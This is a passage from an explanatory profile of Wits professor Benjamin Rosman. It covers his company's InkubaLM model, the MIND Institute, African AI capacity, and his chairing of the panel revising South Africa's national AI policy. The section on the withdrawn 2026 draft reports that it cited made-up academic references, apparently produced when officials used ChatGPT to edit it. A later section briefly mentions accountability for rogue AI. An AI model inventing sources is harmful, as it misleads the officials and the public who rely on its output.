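The company's best-known model is InkubaLM. AcademicJobs' *Benjamin Rosman AI Trailblazer* mentions three possible uses for it, which are chatbots that answer health questions in Zulu or Swahili, translation for schools, and sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative). These examples do not show how well the model performs. A health chatbot in particular would need testing with native speakers, because a fluent answer in Zulu can still be medically wrong.

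The company also does research. Everlyn Chimoto, who works there and at Riara University in Kenya, won the Deep Learning Indaba's 2026 award for the best doctoral thesis. One of her methods selects the most useful half of a training set and keeps 92% of the full set's performance. Savings like this matter more for languages with little text, and for developers with little computing power, than they do for English.

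### The MIND Institute

The SA Jewish Report considers the launch of the MIND Institute Rosman's biggest achievement. The institute opened at Wits in November 2024 to study intelligence in machines, humans and other animals. According to iAfrica, it had 34 fellows and had backed more than 25 projects by the time it won support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, in September 2025. The projects ranged from reinforcement learning to digital humanities, the use of computing to study subjects such as history and literature.

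TechCentral reports that about a third of the fellows are computer scientists. The others include neuroscientists, neuroanatomists, behavioural psychologists, philosophers, artists and policymakers. Rosman justifies the mixture by saying that a large language model and a person can both write an essay but use different mechanisms, and that comparing them might suggest how to build better machines. He describes the institute as an experiment in which "we took some amazing people, put them in a box" and waited for something to happen.

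Google.org gave the institute $1 million, which Rosman said would pay for more academics, students and projects. The University of Edinburgh names IBM as another funder. Rosman told the SA Jewish Report that money is extremely hard to find because the institute does fundamental research and does not promise quick results. Wits University says the institute will also help to start businesses and work with industry on products such as large-scale AI models. Rosman sees no conflict between the research and the commercial work, since he thinks a group that builds the core technology has more to sell. But companies that pay for products usually want them quickly, and fundamental research, such as a study of consciousness by a philosopher and a neuroanatomist, takes longer.

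Two years after the launch, the public record mostly describes the institute's activities. One project helps African musicians explore new uses of AI, and some fellows sit on government advisory panels. In August 2026 the institute was the contact for a seminar on how self-awareness depends on the body and on other people, and on what technology that reads or alters brain activity might reveal about it (Wits University, *The social brain over the life course*, 2026). Numbers of fellows and projects do not show whether the institute has produced discoveries that would not have been made without it, particularly as its fellows were already researchers at Wits. The best evidence would be a result that came from combining their fields, though two years may be too soon to expect one.

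Rosman also says it is the only institute in Africa devoted to developing AI itself. That claim depends on what counts as an institute, since his RAIL Lab had been developing new learning methods at the same university for about ten years.

### The case for building AI in Africa

Journalists and foreign colleagues often ask Rosman for the "African angle" on AI. His reply, which TIME magazine printed in 2025 and TechCentral repeated, was "What's the unique American angle on AI?" He objects to the assumption that Africans can contribute only by supplying data or applying tools that others have invented. He told Wits University that an African lab could come up with something as important as the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT.

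He also gives practical reasons. A foreign system with a local layer on top may not suit its users, and if it fails, someone nearby needs to understand why. Paying for foreign technology also sends money out of the country and exposes South African businesses to decisions made elsewhere, a risk he illustrated with the tariffs Donald Trump imposed in 2025.

Not all of these reasons require building a model from scratch. Researchers who want to understand why a model fails in Zulu can, with training, test and modify an existing one whose inner workings are public. Independence from foreign suppliers is much harder to achieve. A model trained in Johannesburg on rented American servers is still vulnerable to a trade dispute, even if all its code was written in South Africa.

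Computing power is therefore the hardest practical problem. In 2017 the Indaba's organisers could not pay for cloud computing with graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation in deep learning, and three of these chips were among the prizes for the best student posters. Attendees were still discussing the problem at the Lagos event. Nigatu (2026) reports in *An Introspective Look at the African AI Landscape* from a workshop there that talk of sovereignty focuses too much on data. Participants thought it should also cover computing, storage, research, policy, funding and the economic return to local people.

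Rosman's answer is to look for methods that need less computing. He points out that a human brain runs on about as much power as a light bulb, and that a person can solve a problem on the energy from a banana or a sandwich. This is a good reason to study brains, and new ideas can often be tested on small models first. But this does not remove the disadvantage, because once a more efficient method is published, a company with a hundred times as many chips can use it too, and can run a much larger version.

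The Indaba depends partly on Western technology companies for funding. DeepMind was the largest sponsor of the first Indaba, and three of the eight organisers worked for DeepMind or its owner, Google. South African banks, the national science department, Wits and the CSIR also contributed. By 2024 the sponsors included Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Google at Deep Learning Indaba 2026*, Google Research announced that it and Google DeepMind were both sponsoring the Lagos event. Google.org's grant to the MIND Institute adds to this dependence. At Nigatu's workshop, some people wanted incentives for African businesses and investors to provide funding in place of Western money.

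Rosman warned about relying on foreign technology, but in the same interview he welcomed the Google grant because it would increase the number of researchers. The two views are consistent as long as the researchers choose their own questions and can continue their work if the money stops. People trained with a grant keep their skills even if the donor withdraws, but permanent posts and computing are more vulnerable to a loss of funding.

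Those trained people may also leave. In 2017 Mohamed worried that the Indaba itself could lead students to think that successful careers were possible only abroad, and he proposed a larger careers fair with African employers. He also noticed that far fewer applicants were studying for doctorates than for master's degrees. With fewer doctoral graduates, there are fewer supervisors for the next group of students, who then have another reason to go elsewhere.

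People often ask Rosman why he did not take a job at a famous foreign university. He says that in Johannesburg he "basically has the pick of the top students from an entire continent". That explains why a professor might stay, but it doesn't apply to the students, who have no lab of their own yet and may have better-paid offers overseas.

The Indaba's prizewinners include researchers who stayed in Africa and researchers who left. Devon Jarvis, who led the work on model collapse that Rosman co-authored, started learning machine learning as a volunteer at the 2017 Indaba. In 2026 he was runner-up for the doctoral award that Chimoto won, and he has stayed at Wits to set up a computational neuroscience lab. Hellina Hailu Nigatu, who wrote the workshop report, won another of that year's awards for her work on gender bias in translation between Ethiopian languages. She is Ethiopian and works at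 Trinity College Dublin, but her project paid and trained seven female students from Ethiopia, so researchers who leave can still contribute to the continent. A few prizewinners are not enough to establish how common either path is, but the new alumni surveys could do so if they record where people work.

Nigatu also disagrees, in effect, with Rosman about whether it is fair to ask about the "African angle". Participants in her workshop considered whether what makes African AI uniquely African is the researchers, the languages, the location of the conference or the values behind the work. They proposed three groups of values, which she calls relationality, cultural expression and communalism. She argues that adding African languages to a huge data collection does little for Africans if they have no say in what the collection is for.

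The disagreement depends partly on who asks about the African angle. A foreign journalist who asks Rosman about it can imply that general research belongs to somebody else, while African researchers who ask each other want to know whether their work benefits the people around them. Rosman accepts that aim too, as he wants the MIND Institute to build technology that suits African conditions. But his claim that Africans should be free to work on anything does not settle which projects should get scarce money first, and a new theory of learning may compete with a Zulu health chatbot for the same grant.

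Workshop participants also disagreed about the countries that Mohamed had cited as encouraging examples in 2017. Some pointed to the role of government investment in the rise of China and India. Others answered that this progress had harmed communities and the environment, and that African researchers should be allowed to go more slowly. Rosman places more hope in start-ups. He told the SA Jewish Report that South Africa could benefit immensely if it helped to develop AI, and that otherwise foreign powers might dominate and exploit the country.

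### Fellowships and awards

Wits University lists Rosman's honours up to 2024. The SA Jewish Report also mentions his 2025 fellowship from CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, and the University of Edinburgh confirms that he is on TIME's list.

| Year | Honour | What it recognises or supports |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Google Faculty Research Award | Research in machine learning |
| 2020 | Senior Member of the IEEE, an engineering association | Professional experience; a grade of membership, not a prize |
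| 2021 | Google Africa Research Award | Research in Africa |
| 2022 | CIFAR Azrieli Global Scholar | Early-career research; one of 18 people chosen worldwide for 2022–2024 |
| 2024 | National Geographic Explorer | Work that the National Geographic Society supports |
| 2025 | CIFAR Fellow | Research in its Learning in Machines and Brains programme |
| 2025 | TIME100 AI, "Thinkers" category | Influence on AI |

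The CIFAR appointments are the clearest recognition of his research. CIFAR first chose him as a promising early-career scientist and, after that appointment ended, made him a fellow in the same field. The programme combines the study of learning in computers and in brains, as does the MIND Institute.

TIME's editors choose people for its list based on their influence, not the quality of particular papers. According to Wits University, the magazine picked Rosman for building Africa's AI community and for his ambition for the continent to lead in developing the technology. Mohamed and Moiloa, who built that community with him, had already been on the list in 2023.

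## What is his part in South Africa's AI policy, and what does he say about AI's risks?

In May 2026 South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, appointed Rosman to chair a panel of experts that would help repair the national AI policy. The month before, Malatsi had withdrawn the government's draft because its reference list included academic articles that did not exist.

### The draft and its invented references

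Cabinet approved the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) on 25 March 2026, and the government published it on 10 April with two months for public comment. The 86-page draft set out a plan to bring in regulation over three years, starting with risks the government considered unacceptable, then high-risk uses of AI, and later the rest. The department deliberately left much of the wording open so that industry and specialists could help define the terms.

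The draft also proposed seven new institutions. According to TechCentral, they included a National AI Commission, an AI Ethics Board, a National AI Safety Institute and an AI Insurance Superfund. The Superfund would have compensated people harmed by AI. The Citizen's *SA Draft AI Policy unveils superfund and sweeping oversight framework* traces the idea to the Road Accident Fund, which pays people injured on South Africa's roads. Stafford Masie, a technology investor, objected that the draft put governance ahead of infrastructure and risked "regulating away" the country's part in the global AI economy.

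News24's *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) then reported that at least six of the draft policy's 67 references were made up. One was an article on AI law credited to the *South African Journal of Philosophy*. The journal's managing editor said it had published no such article, and nothing by anyone with the first author's surname.

The department told News24 that these were "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the draft's substance. But when Malatsi announced the draft's withdrawal the next day, 26 April, he said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the draft's credibility, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The formal notice, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial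 Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), did not appear until 12 June, two days after the comment period would have closed.

A month after the withdrawal, it was still unclear how the fake references had got into the draft. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* describes a parliamentary hearing on 26 May at which the department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, gave two explanations. She said that two suspended officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the draft without disclosing it. She also linked the references to a document from Chile that officials had translated from Spanish, but did not confirm that the fake ones came from that document.

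### The expert review panel

Malatsi announced the panel on 12 May. Rosman told MyBroadband that the minister had personally chosen and contacted each of the seven members (*Dream team to fix AI policy blunder in South Africa*, 2026).

| Member | Position | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Rosman (chair) | Wits | Reinforcement learning and robotics |
| Vukosi Marivate | University of Pretoria | AI and data science |
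| Alison Gillwald | Research ICT Africa; University of Cape Town | Digital governance |
| Heather Irvine | Bowmans, a law firm | Competition law |
| Tshepo Feela | National Planning Commission | National planning |
| Jabu Mtsweni | CSIR | Cybersecurity |
| Lufuno Tshikalange | Tshikosi Attorneys | Data privacy and cyberlaw |

The members work without pay, and the department required them to declare conflicts of interest. One conflict is that Rosman and Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI, which could gain from a national AI policy that favours local technology. Another is that Google.org helps to fund Rosman's MIND Institute. South African AI researchers of similar standing with no such ties would probably be hard to find, so requiring declarations is more realistic than excluding everyone with ties.

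The panel has five duties, according to Mzekandaba (2026), in *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy*:

- judge whether the withdrawn draft's positions are sound, backed by evidence, and consistent with international practice and the government's priorities
- identify sections to revise, expand or remove, with reasons
- recommend real, published sources to replace the invented ones and strengthen the evidence
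- answer specific questions from the minister in writing
- review the new draft and give a final opinion on whether it reflects the panel's recommendations and whether serious concerns remain.

The third duty needs the most care. If officials wrote a claim first and a chatbot then supplied a false source for it, finding a real source that agrees makes the claim look better supported without testing it. The panel can avoid this by looking for evidence for and against each claim, and by recommending that the department drop claims the evidence doesn't support.

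Malatsi told MPs that much of the old text could be kept because few people had contested its substance before the references came to light. This is weak evidence that the substance was sound, because the draft had been public for only 16 days of a 60-day comment period and many organisations were likely to respond near the end.

### Who decides what

Rosman's panel only makes recommendations on the national AI policy. The department's officials write the new draft, the minister chooses which recommendations to accept, and Cabinet decides whether to release the draft for public comment.

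Rosman told MyBroadband that, under the panel's terms of reference, the government does not have to follow all of the panel's advice, and that the members do not know all the political constraints. The department also gives the panel a document that sets out the government's priorities and the direction of the review.

The final opinion is the panel's best means of influence, because members can use it to record any disagreement with the finished draft. But the duties Mzekandaba lists do not include publishing it. If it stays private, the public will not be able to tell which parts of the draft follow expert advice and which go against it.

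It is also unclear whether officials can turn good advice into a good text. At the May hearing, MPs asked whether the department had the ability to lead in a field that changes quickly. "The truth of the matter is we don't," Malatsi answered. He hopes officials will learn from the experts as they work together.

### Delays and complaints from MPs

The department first planned for the panel to do its review in July and August, with drafting in August and September. The schedule had slipped by September, when Malatsi committed to putting the draft before Cabinet by the end of the financial year, Schutters (2026) reported in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*. Van Rooyen (2026) gave the revised dates in October in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*.

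| Stage | Plan in May 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | August and September 2026 | Deadline of 30 November 2026 |
| Cabinet | November and December 2026 | By March 2027 |
| Public comment | January 2027 | After Cabinet approves the draft |

It is not clear whether the drafters met the 30 November deadline. The government will not publish the new draft until Cabinet approves it for comment, according to *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026), so people outside government cannot yet read it.

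The new dates also rule out Malatsi's target, set in May, of finishing the national AI policy within the financial year that ends in March 2027. If Cabinet approves the draft in March and the public again gets 60 days to comment, the comment period will end in May at the earliest, and officials will still have to consider the responses.

At the May hearing, MPs complained that the department's presentation was too brief and focused more on remedies than on what had gone wrong, ITWeb reported. They questioned the cost of the panel, how Malatsi had selected its members, and why he had not held a larger meeting with interested groups. They also worried that the two suspended officials might be scapegoats.

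Malatsi replied that the department would pay only for logistics such as transport and venues. He said he had looked for a balance of academic, governance, technology and cybersecurity skills in a group small enough to manage, and that the department would still consult others. On the suspensions, he accepted that the department had a "systems challenge" as well as a "people challenge". He explained the mix of skills, but not why a minister whose own draft was under review should pick all the reviewers.

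A second dispute followed in November, when officials working on the redraft told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). The committee was also considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. An Act would give MPs much more control, because Parliament passes laws, while the national AI policy goes through Cabinet.

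### What Rosman wants from the national AI policy

Rosman wants the national AI policy to protect people from real harms, encourage innovation and economic growth, and build the country's long-term capability. In Wits University's *Professor Benjamin Rosman leads South Africa's AI policy panel*, he warns that "if we only regulate, we miss the opportunity", and that pursuing only innovation could deepen inequality or create new risks. He also wants the drafters to consult researchers, industry, civil society, lawyers, labour and the public sector.

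Few people would reject any of Rosman's three aims, but the aims can conflict. Suppose a hospital wants to use a foreign chatbot to answer patients' questions in Zulu. Requiring native speakers to test it first would protect patients and could create work for South African researchers. It would also raise the cost and delay a service that some patients need now. The aims identify what is at stake, but they do not determine how much testing is enough or whether the country needs seven new institutions to oversee it.

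He told MyBroadband that he would look for core principles to guide the panel's advice, both to settle disagreements among its members and to keep the advice from being "just a snapshot" of today's technology. This is sensible because a rule about one kind of model can be out of date within a year. But principles can be too general to apply. A hospital that has to protect patients from harm, for example, still needs to know which tests to run. The withdrawn draft already relied on open-ended language.

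### His warnings about the next few years

Rosman set out his views on risk most fully in November 2026, when he addressed the South African delegation on President Cyril Ramaphosa's visit to Silicon Valley. Patel (2026) reported in *After AI policy setback, Malatsi takes SA's AI ambitions to Silicon Valley* that Malatsi was there too, while the AI policy was still being redrafted.

According to SAnews' *SA urged to build capacity to harness AI opportunities* (2026), Rosman told the delegation that the next two to five years would be among the most consequential ever for technology and society. He pointed to the shift from systems that answer questions to agents that use software and complete substantial work. He warned of widespread disruption to employment, concentrated economic power, cybercrime, and threats to national and international security.

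The withdrawn draft allowed one year to finalise the national AI policy, a second to introduce rules for high-risk uses, and a third to complete the work. If the redraft keeps those stages and the government finalises it in the 2027/28 financial year, the rules for high-risk uses will arrive in 2028/29 and the rest in 2029/30. By then, much of the period Rosman considers decisive will be over. He told the delegation that South Africa could not spend another five years discussing how to begin, and should be learning, investing and building "starting yesterday".

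#### Jobs

Rosman, who chairs a government panel on AI policy, expects AI to cost "ridiculous numbers of jobs" and says that the national AI policy cannot yet fully address this (van Rooyen, 2026, *AI will cost 'ridiculous numbers of jobs', says AI policy panel chair*). The phrase is too vague to test as a forecast. The withdrawn draft policy had a more hopeful emphasis. It listed job creation among AI's opportunities and mentioned high unemployment mainly as an obstacle to adopting the technology.

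He has also said publicly that AI may replace people in more than routine work. One main lesson in *AI*, Education Incorporated's summary of a talk he gave, is how much people may be underestimating AI's potential to replace them. In California, he said that increasingly capable systems could do tasks that once required years of education and training. If he is right, the usual advice to retrain for skilled work will help fewer people than it did in earlier waves of automation.

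Part of the problem is that governments respond to mass unemployment mainly through taxes, welfare, schools and labour law, and the communications department controls none of these. Under the withdrawn draft, other departments would have had to carry out many of the proposals. The panel can recommend that they prepare for job losses, but it cannot make them do so or fund the work.

#### Dependence on foreign systems

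Rosman fears that South Africa will only consume AI built elsewhere, and this is part of his wider case for building AI in Africa. In California, he said the country does not need to build everything itself, but should decide which abilities to develop at home, where to work with foreign partners, and where it "cannot afford" to depend heavily on others.

This is a more practical goal than complete independence. A tourism website could switch to another foreign model if its supplier raised prices, but a tax authority or an electricity grid might not be able to replace its system quickly if the supplier cut it off. A national AI policy could start by listing the services that would have trouble switching. Rosman also pointed out that others are already deciding who owns the models, who controls the infrastructure, who captures the value and who sets the rules, so South Africa has less time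 to choose than it may seem.

#### Accountability and alignment

In a TechCentral interview from 4 December, *Benjamin Rosman on SA's AI policy, jobs and rogue AI* (2026), Rosman discusses, among other subjects, who is accountable when an AI system goes rogue. He had told the delegation in November that South Africa needs institutions and policies to keep increasingly powerful systems under meaningful human oversight.

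The withdrawn draft is a good example of oversight that was not meaningful. Nobody caught its false references during drafting, internal review or Cabinet approval. Malatsi admitted that the department had relied on staff to disclose their use of AI and had no system to check for undisclosed use. People could read the document line by line, yet MPs and the department still disagreed about how far the blame extended beyond two officials. Responsibility will be harder to assign when an AI agent takes thousands of actions that nobody approved individually.

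The proposed Superfund would have dealt with only part of this problem. It could have helped victims who could not identify or sue the person at fault. But if the public paid for the damage, companies would have had less reason to prevent it, unless the fund charged them according to the risks they created.

Rosman researches alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values. This work includes the MoralityGym benchmark, which uses moral rules ranked in advance. A country first has to settle whose values such rules should express, and Rosman told Wits University that AI governance in South Africa has to reflect the country's constitutional values and social realities. In Matharu's podcast interview *Can Robots Learn?*, he also asks, "If we could have infinite intelligence, what would we do with it?"

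Rosman does not mention human extinction or a pause in AI development in his reported remarks in California, or in his comments to MyBroadband and Wits University about the panel. This does not mean that he dismisses the risk of extinction or opposes a pause. His call to build quickly concerns South Africa, which is far behind the leading developers, and someone could support it and still want limits on the most powerful systems elsewhere.
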